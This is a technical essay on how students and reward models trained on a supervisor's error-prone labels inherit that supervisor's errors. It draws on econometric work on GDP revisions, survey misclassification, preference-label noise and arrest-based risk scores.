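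Government statistics provide a cleaner test, because statisticians revise their estimates as more data arrives. The United States publishes an "advance" estimate of gross domestic product (GDP) about a month after each quarter ends, before source data for many components is available. Later revisions use fuller surveys and tax records. A separate measure, gross domestic income (GDI), estimates the same total by adding up incomes instead of spending.

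Using data from 1984 to 2004, Nalewaik regressed each estimate of growth on the same explanatory variables, which were the growth of a broad stock index in the current quarter and in each of the previous six.

| Outcome | Variance of the estimates | Sum of the coefficients | Standard error of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance GDP growth | 3.1 | 0.149 | 0.055 |
| Latest GDP growth | 4.2 | 0.221 | 0.060 |
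| Latest GDI growth | 4.8 | 0.337 | 0.069 |

If the errors in the early estimates were classical, revision would have reduced the variance and left the coefficients about the same. Instead, the variance and the coefficients both rose. The coefficient increase from the advance to the latest GDP figures is 0.072 (standard error 0.036), and the further increase to GDI is 0.116 (standard error 0.040). Nalewaik's explanation is that stock prices contain information about the economy that the statisticians did not have.

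Two results count against the alternative explanation that stock prices are reacting to mistakes in the corporate profit figures included in GDI. Those mistakes should be larger in the early GDI estimates, yet the sum of the coefficients there is only 0.156, and taking profits out of GDI raises the sum to 0.403. GDI may lack information too, in which case 0.337 is still too low. *Missing Variation in the Great Moderation* (Nalewaik, 2014) later suggested that such biases may be part of why economists missed the severity of the shocks behind the Great Recession.

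The standard errors in the table are smallest for the poorest data. Nalewaik explains this by imagining an analyst who has the true outcomes but replaces them with predictions from the regressors and a few other variables, then runs the regression on the predictions. The coefficients stay the same, but the standard errors shrink, and they reach zero if the predictions use only the regressors. A supervisor's best guesses also leave out variation that the supervisor could not foresee, so a student fits them easily. The student's error on held-out labels will then be smaller than its error on the truth.

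### When the student has evidence the supervisor lacked

Whether best guesses mislead a student depends on whose evidence is better. Suppose first that the student inputs are part of what the supervisor saw, as when a teacher reads the whole essay and the student gets only the word count. If the teacher has used the evidence well, averaging the best guesses over all essays with the same word count gives

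$$E[W \mid X] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid Z] \mid X\,\big] = E[Y \mid X].$$

The student learns what it would have learned from true labels, even if the teacher knew little about any single essay. Random errors added to the teacher's best guess do not change this. The result also holds if the student has inputs the teacher did not see, as long as those inputs contain no information about Y beyond what Z contains.

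Suppose a teacher who knows no chemistry grades chemistry essays. The deserved score is Y = 3 + F, where F measures factual accuracy and has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The teacher can judge only fluency, G, which has the same mean and variance and a correlation of 0.6 with F. If the relation between F and G is linear, the best guess of Y based on G is 3 + 0.6G, and the teacher gives that score.

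| Student inputs | Learned from true labels | Learned from the teacher | Mean squared error on the truth after learning from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3 + 0.6G | 3 + 0.6G | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | 3 + F | 3 + 0.36F | 0.41 |
| Both | 3 + F | 3 + 0.6G | 0.64 |

A student given only fluency learns the right weight for it, but a student given only accuracy learns 36% of accuracy's real weight, because the teacher can predict 36% of the variance in accuracy from fluency. Nalewaik derives the same shrinkage for a single regressor. A student given both inputs can reproduce the teacher's score exactly from fluency, so it gives accuracy no weight. Adding fluency to a student that already has accuracy therefore makes its predictions worse.

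The teacher in this example has acted reasonably. Likewise, the people in Christiano and colleagues' vault example could draw the best possible conclusions from the footage and still train a reporter to ignore anything the footage doesn't show.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes how people and models can each lack information that the other has. A physician may look at an electrocardiogram that the model never receives, and a social worker may have learned something over the phone that is not in the file. People can also be unaware of variables that the model uses, because their organization withholds them or because the dataset is too large for anyone to read. Both gaps can occur in the same case, but only the gap in what people know threatens the result above.

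### Errors driven by a cue

The supervisor must also use the evidence well. A teacher who gives length more weight than it deserves makes an error of the form

$$e = \delta(C - c_0) + \varepsilon,$$

where C is the cue, δ is the undeserved credit per unit of the cue, and c₀ is the level at which the average label is right. For the teacher in the worked example, δ is a quarter point per hundred words and c₀ is 400 words. If ε averages zero given the inputs, the student learns the mistake to the extent that its inputs predict the cue:

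$$E[W \mid X] = E[Y \mid X] + \delta\,(E[C \mid X] - c_0).$$

The credit can be negative, as it would be if the trainee teachers in Fleckenstein and colleagues' study undervalue length. Nalewaik notes that misused evidence generally biases regressions, and that nobody can tell the size or direction of the bias without knowing how the estimator misused the evidence.

In Bound and Krueger's data, some personal characteristics work like weak cues to the error in reported earnings. Married men and younger men tended to under-report their earnings. Together, the characteristics explained 1 to 2% of the variance in men's errors and 5 to 9% in women's, but the estimated biases were small compared with the characteristics' usual effects on earnings.

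A supervisor can rely on a cue without relying on it too much. If someone rewrites a chemistry essay in more fluent prose without changing the facts, the teacher who knows no chemistry will give it a higher score. This shows that the teacher uses fluency, but not that fluent essays get higher scores than they deserve on average. In the example they don't, because fluent essays are also more accurate. To find out whether fluent essays are scored too high, the school needs true scores for essays at different levels of fluency.

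When a student model marks essays like the ones it trained on, it does harm only by giving fluency more credit than its link with accuracy justifies. If pupils later learn to polish their prose to get higher marks from the model, fluency will predict accuracy less well, and some of the credit that was once justified will become error.

### One-sided errors

Some supervisors err almost entirely in one direction. A programmer who reviews code and counts the bugs will miss some but will seldom report one that isn't there. The error is then

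$$e = -u + \varepsilon, \qquad u \ge 0,$$

where u is the number of missed bugs and ε is ordinary noise. The student's slopes would still be right if the reviewer missed the same number on average in every file, but usually the reviewer misses more in some files than in others.

Suppose all the code has one bug per hundred lines, and the reviewer finds 90% of the bugs in 100-line files but only 60% in 1,000-line files, because they get tired. The reviewer's average counts are then 0.9 and 6 instead of 1 and 10. The student learns from these counts that each additional hundred lines adds 0.57 bugs rather than 1. Someone who divides the student's predictions by file length will wrongly conclude that longer files have fewer bugs per line.

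Millimet and Parmeter (2022), in *Accounting for Skewed or One-Sided Measurement Error in the Dependent Variable*, found that even modest skew in the error can distort a regression substantially, especially when the spread of the error differs between cases. Unlike a symmetric error around zero, a one-sided error has an average that changes with its spread. If u follows the positive half of a normal distribution, for example, its mean is about 0.8 times the scale of that distribution, so doubling the scale doubles the average error.

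They assessed two remedies in simulations and in three replications of earlier studies. One is the stochastic frontier model, which economists developed to measure how far firms fall short of the best attainable output. It treats the residual as the sum of symmetric noise and a shortfall that cannot be negative, and estimates both by assuming the shapes of their distributions. The other, nonlinear least squares, adds a formula for the average shortfall to the regression and estimates the two jointly. Both require the analyst to make assumptions about the shortfall. If long files really have fewer bugs per line, a model that attributes the whole difference to missed bugs will correct for an error the reviewer didn't make.

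Real errors may lean in one direction without all going that way. In German survey data, *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* reports that people understated their earnings on average across the whole earnings distribution. Some overstated them, but the share who did so fell as earnings rose. This pattern combines a general downward shift with something like a pull towards the average, and the study does not classify it clearly as either. The possible reasons it lists for misreporting include poor knowledge, confusion about which payments to count, and a wish to seem neither rich nor poor.

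### Telling the kinds apart

Some of the most useful checks need no true outcomes. One is to see whether the supervisor gives the same label twice. If a teacher marks the same essays again some weeks later, without seeing or remembering the earlier marks, errors from settled habits will recur, so any differences come from slips. Half the variance of the difference between the two marks estimates the variance of the slips. In Bound and Krueger's data, the correlation between a person's errors in consecutive years was 0.40 for men and 0.10 for women, so the men's errors were partly due to habit or circumstance.

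Giving the supervisor more time or evidence can help show which kind of error the original labels contain. If they contain slips, more care should remove some of them and bring the labels closer together. If they are best guesses, new evidence should spread them out, as it did for GDP. The original label also can't be used to predict how a best guess will be revised, whereas a label that was unusually high because of a slip will tend to come down.

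If the student's inputs predict the revisions, they contain evidence that the supervisor lacked or misused the first time, and the student is likely to give that evidence the wrong weight. Nalewaik cites two studies in which asset prices predicted revisions to GDP. The school could have the teacher re-mark a hundred essays with a chemist's help, then test whether the facts in the text predict which scores change.

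Asking supervisors is often enough to find out what they looked at. A teacher may have read only the opening page, or an annotator may have had no access to the documents that a summary was based on. Rewriting an essay so that only the suspected cue changes can show whether the label changes too, within the limits described above.

With true outcomes for some cases, the school can compute the errors directly and compare them with both the truth and the labels.

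| Kind of error | Correlation of the error with the truth | Correlation of the error with the label | Another sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Zero | Positive | Second labels differ from the first |
| Pull towards the overall average | Negative | Either sign | All slopes shrink by the same factor |
| Best guess | Negative | Zero | Labels spread out as evidence improves |
| Cue | Depends on how the cue relates to quality | Usually positive | Labels change when only the cue does |
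| One-sided undercount | Negative if misses grow with the true count | Depends on the misses | Errors are skewed downwards |

One supervisor can make several kinds of error at once. In the 1977 data, 12% of the men below the Social Security limit reported their earnings to the exact dollar and more than 40% were within 2.5%, but a few were far off. Some probably had a tax form at hand while others were guessing. Different kinds of error can also offset each other, which makes them harder to detect. Slips add variance to the labels and best guesses remove it, so a supervisor who does both may produce labels with the same variance as the true values.

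When an error has several parts, the largest may affect the student least. In the worked example, random errors account for 80% of the error variance of the teacher who favors long essays, but a student with enough essays learns only the errors that make up the other 20%.

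## Yes-or-no labels and preference comparisons

Many training labels answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an essay should pass, whether a file contains a bug, or whether response A is better than response B. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the supervisor error e = W − Y can only be −1, 0 or 1, which rules out classical error in the textbook sense.

### Why the error depends on the truth

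A teacher can only err downwards when the true label is 1 and upwards when it is 0, so the error is negatively correlated with the truth, as Bergin (2011) points out in a thesis on job changes in Ireland.

How strongly depends on two error rates. The false-positive rate, a₀, is the share of true 0s that the supervisor labels 1, and the false-negative rate, a₁, is the share of true 1s that the supervisor labels 0. The average error is then a₀ among true 0s and −a₁ among true 1s. If p is the share of true 1s, the covariance of the error with the truth is p(1 − p) times the difference between these averages:

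$$\mathrm{Cov}(e, Y) = p(1-p)(-a_1 - a_0) = -p(1-p)(a_0 + a_1).$$

As long as the true answers vary, this is zero only if the supervisor makes no mistakes. Even purely careless mistakes therefore act like a pull towards the middle, with a₀ + a₁ in place of k.

For a student, what matters is whether the average error changes with its inputs. Write π(x) for the true probability of a yes at inputs x. The average error there is

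$$E[e \mid X = x] = a_0\,(1 - \pi(x)) - a_1\,\pi(x).$$

If the error rates are constant and not both zero, the expected error changes whenever π(x) does, so any input that helps to predict the truth also helps to predict the error. Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, conclude that error in a binary outcome is necessarily non-classical and leads to bias, though they note in a footnote that the bias can vanish if the error rates depend on the inputs in a peculiar way. False passes and false fails would have to be equally common at every value of the inputs. This would happen if a teacher passed a random 30% of the essays in any group where 30% deserve to pass, which few teachers do.

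### Constant error rates

For yes-or-no labels, the useful counterpart of classical error is an error rate that does not vary with the student's inputs among cases with the same true label. The teacher may wrongly fail more essays than they wrongly pass, but among essays that deserve to fail, they are as likely to pass a long one as a short one. Meyer and Mittag call such errors "conditionally random".

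A label of 1 is either a true 1 that the supervisor got right or a true 0 that the supervisor got wrong, so

$$P(W=1 \mid x) = (1-a_1)\,\pi(x) + a_0\,(1-\pi(x)) = a_0 + (1 - a_0 - a_1)\,\pi(x).$$

With enough data, a flexible student learns this probability instead of π(x). This holds for both squared error and log loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no labels, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gave to the label.

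| True probability | Learned, both rates 0.2 | Learned, a₀ = 0 and a₁ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The cases stay in the correct order as long as a₀ + a₁ is below 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the labels contain no information about the truth, and if it is above 1, the order reverses. Even when the order is correct, the probabilities are wrong. With both rates at 0.2, the learned probability never rises above 0.8, so a school that has a person check every essay with less than a 90% chance of passing would check all of them.

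The threshold stays at 0.5 only if the two error rates are equal. The last column of the table shows a code reviewer who misses 40% of the files with bugs and never raises a false alarm. A student trained on this reviewer's labels gives a probability of 0.48 to a file that has an 80% chance of containing a bug, so a threshold of 0.5 would clear the file. Someone who knows the error rates can move the threshold to a₀ + (1 − a₀ − a₁)/2, which is 0.3 for this reviewer.

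Differences between groups shrink by the same factor, 1 − a₀ − a₁. Bergin gives an example with 20 workers, ten of whom have a characteristic that makes people more likely to change jobs. Eight of those ten changed jobs and four of the other ten did, so the true difference is 0.4. If, in both groups, the survey records half of the stayers as changers and a quarter of the changers as stayers, the recorded shares are 0.7 and 0.6, and the difference is 0.1, a quarter of its true size.

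### Error rates that vary with a cue

Suppose the teacher wrongly fails 20% of deserving essays at any length. Among essays that deserve to fail, the teacher wrongly passes 20% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones. Take two essays, one short and one long, that each have a 0.3 chance of deserving to pass. The student learns

$$0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.38 \quad\text{for the short essay,}\qquad 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.66 \quad\text{for the long one.}$$

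With a threshold of 0.5, it fails the short essay and passes the long one. It passes every long essay, because the learned probability for long essays is always between 0.6 and 0.8.

Essays of different lengths can also be ranked in the wrong order, even though a₀ + a₁ is below 1 at both lengths. A short essay with a 0.7 chance of deserving to pass gets 0.62, less than the long essay with a 0.3 chance. Only comparisons between essays of the same length are still correct.

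For a student that fits a straight line to one input, the distortion depends on where the mistakes are. Since e is 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise, the slope from regressing e on X is

$$\frac{P(\mathrm{FP})\,(\bar{x}_{FP} - \bar{x}) - P(\mathrm{FN})\,(\bar{x}_{FN} - \bar{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(X)},$$

where P(FP) and P(FN) are the shares of all cases that are false positives and false negatives, and the barred terms are the average input among false positives, among false negatives and overall. Meyer and Mittag derive the version for several inputs. False passes among long essays raise the slope on length, and false fails among long essays lower it.

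### Why logit and probit go wrong

Constant error rates do one kind of harm to a straight-line student, which is to shrink its slopes. They do more to logit and probit, the standard regressions for yes-or-no outcomes. Both assume that

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = F(x'\beta),$$

where F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Logit uses the logistic curve and probit the cumulative normal distribution. But with errors in the labels, the probability of a 1 rises only from a₀ to 1 − a₁, and no choice of β makes F do that.

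The mismatch is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which logit models as a straight-line function of the inputs. Suppose both error rates are 0.2. As the true probability goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the true log-odds rise by 2.2, but the log-odds of the label rise by only 1.05. From 0.9 to 0.99, the true log-odds rise by another 2.4 and those of the label by only 0.3. The log-odds of the label therefore follow a curve that flattens at both ends, and the slope that logit fits depends on which cases are in the data.

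Bergin shows the misfit in 1,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 cases each, in which 10% of true 1s were labeled 0 and 10% of true 0s were labeled 1. The case with the lowest true probability had the label 1 in about 10% of the simulations, but the fitted probit predicted 0.04%. Among the cases ranked 2,001 to 3,000 from the bottom, 24% had the label 1 and the probit predicted 36%. Without label errors, the prediction was within about one percentage point of the actual share.

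Logit and probit are sensitive to a few bad labels because log loss is very large for confident mistakes. If the model gives a 99.9% chance to a yes and the label is a mistaken no, the loss is 6.9, compared with 0.001 if the label were correct. Flattening the curve is the easiest way to reduce such losses. Hausman reports simulations in which as little as 2% misclassification caused significant bias even in large samples.

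A neural network is flexible enough to fit the flattened curve, so it avoids this extra problem. It still learns the compressed probabilities.

### Correcting for constant rates

Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the Dependent Variable in a Discrete-Response Setting*, proposed putting the error rates into the model. They fit

$$P(W=1 \mid x) = a_0 + (1 - a_0 - a_1)\,F(x'\beta)$$

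by maximum likelihood, estimating a₀, a₁ and β together from the error-prone labels alone.

Bergin explains that extreme cases make it possible to estimate the error rates from the labels themselves. If a model gives some workers almost no chance of having changed jobs, but 6% of them are recorded as changers, then the false-positive rate is probably about 6%. The method must also assume that a₀ + a₁ is below 1, since otherwise a set of mostly right labels and a set of mostly wrong labels with the signs of β reversed would fit equally well. It also needs the S-shape, because for a straight-line model the formula gives another straight line, and the data cannot distinguish a small effect measured well from a large effect measured badly.

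Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton applied the method to job changes in the Current Population Survey. They estimated that 6% of people who had stayed in their jobs were recorded as changers, and that 31% of changers were recorded as stayers. Allowing for these errors changed many of the other coefficients by large amounts. A version of the method that does not assume a particular shape for F gave similar error rates, which is some evidence that the result did not depend on assuming a normal curve.

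The method can be hard to use with smaller samples. *The Effect of Misclassifications in Probit Models* (Hug, 2010) repeated the original simulations with samples of 1,000 to 5,000 cases, which are more typical of political science. When the two error rates were equal and the model estimated a single rate, the correction was generally preferable to plain probit at error rates of 5% or more, though this depended on the sample size and the coefficient. When the model estimated the two equal rates separately, plain probit did better at all these sample sizes. The estimation also often failed to converge, depending on the starting values.

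### A test with real errors

Meyer and Mittag checked the correction against the truth, using survey answers about food stamps, a US programme that helps poor households buy food, linked to administrative records from Illinois and Maryland. Meyer, Mittag and Goerge had used such records in *Errors in Survey Reporting and Imputation and Their Effects on Estimates* and found that 23% to 50% of households that received food stamps did not report receiving them, depending on the survey.

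In the American Community Survey, a large household survey run by the Census Bureau, the false-negative rate was 26% and the false-positive rate was 2.4%. When Meyer and Mittag added random errors at these rates to the true records, the slopes of a straight-line model shrank by about 28%, as the formula predicts. But with the real survey answers, the coefficient for households headed by someone aged 50 or over was only 10% too small, and the one for income relative to the poverty line was 6% too large. The real error rates varied with these characteristics, which happened to offset most of the shrinkage.

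The correction assumes constant rates, so it removed a shrinkage that had mostly cancelled already. These are the probit coefficients:

| | True records | Survey answers, no correction | Correction with estimated rates | Correction with the actual average rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income relative to poverty line | −0.0060 | −0.0071 | −0.0188 | −0.0094 |
| Head of household 50 or over | −0.41 | −0.42 | −0.83 | −0.53 |

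The method estimated the false-negative rate at 61%, more than twice the true figure, and doubled the age coefficient. Supplying the correct average rates helped, but the estimates were still further from the truth than the uncorrected ones. With artificial errors at constant rates, the same procedure with known rates had removed nearly all the bias in these two coefficients.

The two biases offset each other by coincidence in this dataset, and in another they could add together. The estimated error rates did not reveal the problem, because a cue that changes the labels at one end of the data can look the same as a high error rate there. An analyst without the records would have had a precise estimate of 61% (standard error 2 points) and no reason to doubt it.

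### Recovering the order from a distorted report

Constant error rates compress the probabilities along a straight line. Many supervisors distort their reports in less regular ways. In *Nonclassical Measurement Error in the Outcome Variable*, Breunig and Martin (2021) ask how much we can still learn about the true outcome if we know only that better cases get better reports on average. They assume the true outcome is continuous, such as the quality of an essay, but the report can be a rounded score or a category, including a pass-or-fail verdict.

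They divide the inputs into two groups. The inputs C may affect the report directly, as length does for a teacher who favours it. The inputs Z may affect the average report only through the true outcome, once C is fixed. Suppose also that the average report never falls as the true outcome rises, and that the part of the true outcome that the inputs leave unexplained is independent of Z given C. Under these and some technical conditions,

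$$E[W \mid Z, C] = H\big(g(Z, C),\, C\big),$$

where g is the average true outcome and H is strictly increasing in g. The function H can be any such curve, and it can be a different curve for each value of C.

The average label therefore correctly orders cases that have the same C. It also shows whether each input in Z raises or lowers the true outcome, and the ratio of two inputs' effects. It doesn't show the sizes of the effects, because stretching g and squeezing H to match would produce the same labels. Breunig and Martin need further assumptions to recover the sizes. One way is to assume that g is a sum of separate functions of the inputs in Z, and that the supervisor's average report is correct at two values of Z with different true averages.

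The independence condition is stronger than it looks, because a teacher who never ranks a better essay below a worse one can still produce misleading group averages. Suppose two groups of essays have the same average quality, but one is more varied, and the teacher's scores stop at 6. The cap takes more points from the varied group, so its average score is lower.

Breunig and Martin applied their method to a German survey that showed people past stock market returns and then asked what returns they expected. Expectations rose with the returns shown, but by smaller amounts as those returns increased. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the displayed returns affected people's answers only through their beliefs, which is plausible because the survey chose what to display. It is much harder to name a feature of an essay that affects the teacher's score only through quality. A student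 that reads the whole text has many inputs that could belong in C, and the result does not help compare essays that differ in the inputs that do.

### Preference comparisons

Reward models learn from yes-or-no labels too. An annotator sees two responses, A and B, and the label is 1 if they choose A. Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a reward r and

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

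where σ is the logistic curve. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is a logit regression on the differences between the two responses' features, as *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (2024) notes. The problems of logit therefore carry over. Let Y be the choice of a well-informed judge, which follows the Bradley–Terry model, and W the annotator's choice.

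In a preference comparison, which response we call A is arbitrary, and swapping the names turns a false positive into a false negative. If the two error rates are constant, they must therefore be equal, and a single flip rate *a* describes both. This holds even if an annotator favours the response on the left, provided the developer randomizes the positions. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) uses a model of this kind, in which each annotator reverses the true order with their own fixed probability.

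If the flip rate a is constant and below one half, then for every pair, annotators more often choose the same response that the judge would more often choose, so 0.5 remains the correct threshold. However, the flips do not preserve the strength of the preference, and they reduce the information in each label. With 20% flips, each comparison carries at most 36% of the information of a correct one, because the factor 1 − 2a enters squared, so the developer needs at least 2.8 times as many comparisons.

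*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports simulations in which between 10% and 80% of the comparisons had their preference probabilities replaced by random values from 0.4 to 0.6. These values average one half, so altering 80% of the comparisons is much like flipping 40% of all labels. Regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned model, rose with the share of altered comparisons.

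A reward model used to choose the best of several responses only has to rank them correctly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes correct ranking the explicit aim of training and proves that if a model agrees closely enough with noisy annotations, it will, with high probability, also rank responses as the true reward does.

But the overall ranking can still be wrong even when most labels for each compared pair are right. A Bradley–Terry model adds up reward differences along chains of comparisons, and flipped labels shrink large differences more than small ones. Suppose A's true reward is 5 above B's, D's is 1.5 above B's, and C's is 1.5 above D's. C is then 3 above B, so A is the best of the four. If annotators compare only A with B, D with B and C with D, and flip 20% of the labels, the model learns that A is 1.36 above B and C is 1.61 above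 B, so it ranks C first. Direct comparisons of A and C would provide evidence against this ranking, and a model that includes the flip rate, as in the correction by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, would avoid the mistake.

The assumption of a constant flip rate is also doubtful. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes the noise in binary preference labels as simple flips, but its list of causes includes cognitive biases, which affect some pairs more than others. Some variation in the rate is harmless. People make more mistakes when two responses are nearly equal, but if those mistakes go in both directions, the majority still favours the better response.

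A preference for length is different because it makes errors in one direction more common. Suppose annotators choose the longer response in 40% of the pairs where the judge would choose the shorter one, and make the opposite mistake in only 10%. If the judge ignores length and chooses the longer response half the time, the annotators choose it 65% of the time, and the reward model learns to score longer responses higher. In pairs where the judge chooses the longer response only 30% of the time, the annotators still choose it 55% of the time. The reward model then gives the higher score to the worse response, even though annotators agree with the judge in most of these pairs.

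## Deciding which inputs the student may see

With enough data, an extra input never makes a flexible student's predictions worse on average if the labels are true, but it can if they come from a supervisor, because the student copies whatever part of the supervisor's error its inputs predict. The choice of inputs therefore determines which errors the student can learn.

### A worked example

Suppose the score an essay deserves is Y = a + b, where a is the quality of its argument and b is the accuracy of its facts. The teacher judges arguments well, cannot check facts, and gives undeserved credit for length, c. The reported label is

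$$W = a + c + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is a random slip. Measure each part from its average, so that every mean is 0, and suppose that a, b, c and ε are independent and each have a variance of 1. The supervisor error is then e = c + ε − b. It has three independent parts, so the teacher's mean squared error is 3.

A flexible student with plenty of data learns the average label at each value of its inputs, so the parts of the label it cannot see average to zero. A student that sees a, b and c therefore predicts a + c. Its error is c − b, which has two independent parts and a mean square of 2. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

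| Student inputs | Learned prediction | Prediction minus truth | Squared error on the truth | Squared error with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | a + c | c − b | 2 | 0 |
| a and b | a | −b | 1 | 0 |
| a | a | −b | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | −a − b | 2 | 1 |
| b and c | c | c − a − b | 3 | 1 |

The student given every input has lower error than the teacher, but only because the teacher's slips average out. Removing length from its inputs halves its error. Removing the facts as well has no further effect, because the teacher's scores contain no information about them. A student given only the facts and length does as badly as the teacher.

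The example suggests a rule: withhold what misleads the supervisor, and keep what the supervisor reads correctly. An input that the supervisor ignores, like b, does neither good nor harm here. The rule assumes that someone can remove inputs one at a time. (A student able to represent only the sum a + b would do better than any in the table, with an error of 0.5, which becomes relevant for pretrained students.)

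### Withholding everything the supervisor saw

A stricter policy is to hide all the evidence the supervisor used, so that the student can't copy the supervisor's judgment. In the example, this leaves only b. The student can no longer learn the teacher's taste for length, but it can't learn anything else either, because the labels are unrelated to b. It therefore gives every essay the average score, and its error is 2, the same as with no inputs.

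The policy works if the remaining inputs predict the truth and, among cases with the same true label, are unrelated to the supervisor's errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes such a case, which Blum and Mitchell introduced as co-training. Each example has two "views". The supervisor's labels depend only on the first view, the student sees only the second, and the two views are independent given the true label.

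Suppose a doctor labels patients as sick or healthy from an X-ray, and the student sees only a blood test. Suppose also that the doctor's error rates for sick patients and for healthy patients are the same at every blood result. As with any constant error rates, the student learns probabilities that are compressed but in the right order. For example, if half the patients are sick, the doctor is right 80% of the time for both groups, and the blood test is right 95% of the time for both groups, then a patient with a positive blood test has a 95% chance of being sick, but the student learns to predict 77%. Since 77% is still above one half, the student's verdicts match the blood test and are right 95% of the time.

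*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) extended the co-training result to inputs that do not determine the true label. It also showed how to estimate unknown error rates from the noisy labels. Like the correction by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, this requires that most labels are right and that some cases are practically conclusive in each direction, such as patients with blood results that almost never occur in healthy people.

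Argument and facts fail the test because they are parts of the deserved score, whereas the X-ray and the blood test show effects of the disease. Among essays that deserve the same score, those with better facts have weaker arguments, so the teacher underrates them. The average error given b is −b, which cancels the credit that accurate facts deserve.

The medical example can fail too. A mild case may leave only faint traces on the X-ray and in the blood. The doctor then tends to miss the sick patients whose blood results are closest to normal, and the student learns to classify them as healthy too.

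### When an extra input makes predictions worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (*Science Advances*, 2024) describes exactly what adding one input to a model does. In it, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel argue against the common advice to give a model all the available data.

Let X be the inputs the student already has, and let Z now be an input, or several, that it might also get. Write Ŵ(X) for the average label given X, and Ŵ(X, Z) for the average label given both. Their Theorem 1 is that adding Z changes the mean squared error on the truth by

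$$E\big[(\hat W(X,Z)-Y)^2\big]-E\big[(\hat W(X)-Y)^2\big] = G - 2\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat W(X,Z),\,Y \mid X)\big],$$

where

$$G = E[\mathrm{Var}(W \mid X)] - E[\mathrm{Var}(W \mid X, Z)]$$

is the improvement in squared error on the labels, which is never negative.

This follows from expanding the two squares. The Y² terms cancel. The two predictions have the same mean, so their mean squares differ by the difference between their variances, which is G. The remaining terms, the products of the predictions with Y, reduce to the covariance among cases that share the same X.

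A better fit to the labels counts against the student because adding Z makes its predictions more spread out, and this extra spread adds to the error unless it follows the truth. Adding Z helps only if the average covariance is more than half of G. With true labels the covariance equals G, so the error falls by G. In the essay example, giving length to a student that already has a and b lowers its squared error on the labels by 1. Length has no covariance with the deserved score, so the squared error on the truth rises by 1.

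Their Corollary 1 gives a simpler test for a single input, Z, that affects the prediction linearly. The test compares cases with the same X. If Z is positively related to the label and negatively related to the truth on average, or the reverse, the student does strictly better without Z. The same holds if Z is unrelated to the truth, as long as adding Z changes the predictions.

Opposite signs are sufficient for leaving an input out, but not necessary. Let w be the weight that the student gives to Z, let w* be the weight that Z deserves given X, and let V be the average variance of Z among cases with the same X. Theorem 1 then reduces to

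$$V\,(w^2 - 2ww^*).$$

This is positive if w and w* have opposite signs, or if they have the same sign and w is more than twice w*. So an input whose weight has the right sign is worth keeping unless the supervisor gives it more than double the correct weight.

The teacher's scores rise by 0.75 points per hundred words when they should rise by 0.5. A student that sees only length should still use it as an input, because its mean squared error is 0.6875 with length and 1.0625 without. But if the student can judge the argument and the facts directly, nearly any credit for length may be too much once those are known.

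The rule about keeping inputs that the supervisor reads correctly needs the same qualification. The teacher who knew no chemistry gave fluency a weight that was right for someone with no other evidence but wrong for a student that could also see whether the facts were accurate.

If the error is additive and independent of all the inputs, the usual advice is right. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove in their supplement that, in this case, adding inputs never increases the mean squared error on the truth. Their proof uses independence only to make the average error constant across inputs, so the result holds for any error that is classical for the full set of inputs.

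### Arrests as a measure of crime

US courts often use risk scores to help decide whether to detain someone before trial. The scores should predict crime, but developers train them on arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built a simple model of this problem with two periods, in which every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Arrests in each period depend on behaviour in that period, on how heavily police patrol the neighbourhood, and on chance. The student predicts later arrests from earlier arrests, either alone or together with the neighbourhood.

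Suppose that the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, and set the model's other three parameters to 0.4. These are the effect of behaviour on arrests, the effect of the neighbourhood on arrests, and the covariance between earlier and later behaviour. The covariances that the student needs are then:

- 0.4² + 0.4² × 0.4 = 0.224 between earlier and later arrests
- 0.4 between the neighbourhood and arrests in either period
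- 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 between earlier arrests and later behaviour
- 0 between the neighbourhood and later behaviour

Ordinary regression formulas give the rest.

| | Earlier arrests only | Earlier arrests and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weight on earlier arrests | 0.224 | 0.076 |
| Learned weight on neighbourhood | none | 0.370 |
| Root mean squared error on later arrests | 0.975 | 0.914 |
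| Root mean squared error on later behaviour | 0.989 | 1.068 |

Adding the neighbourhood improves predictions of arrests but worsens predictions of behaviour. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of exactly 1 on behaviour, so the student that sees the neighbourhood does worse than one that sees no inputs at all.

To see why, suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood and the other in a quiet one. The first person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence is more likely to lead to an arrest where there are more police. Behaviour persists, so that person is also likely to commit fewer offences later. A regression on true behaviour would therefore give the neighbourhood a weight of −0.076, but the student gives it +0.370 because the first person is still more likely to be arrested again.

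An arrest record is a *collider*, a variable with two or more causes. Holding it fixed makes its causes negatively related even if they are otherwise unrelated. Without the arrest record, the correct weight on neighbourhood would be zero, and the student would still give it too much weight. Conditioning on the record makes the correct weight negative, while the student's weight is positive.
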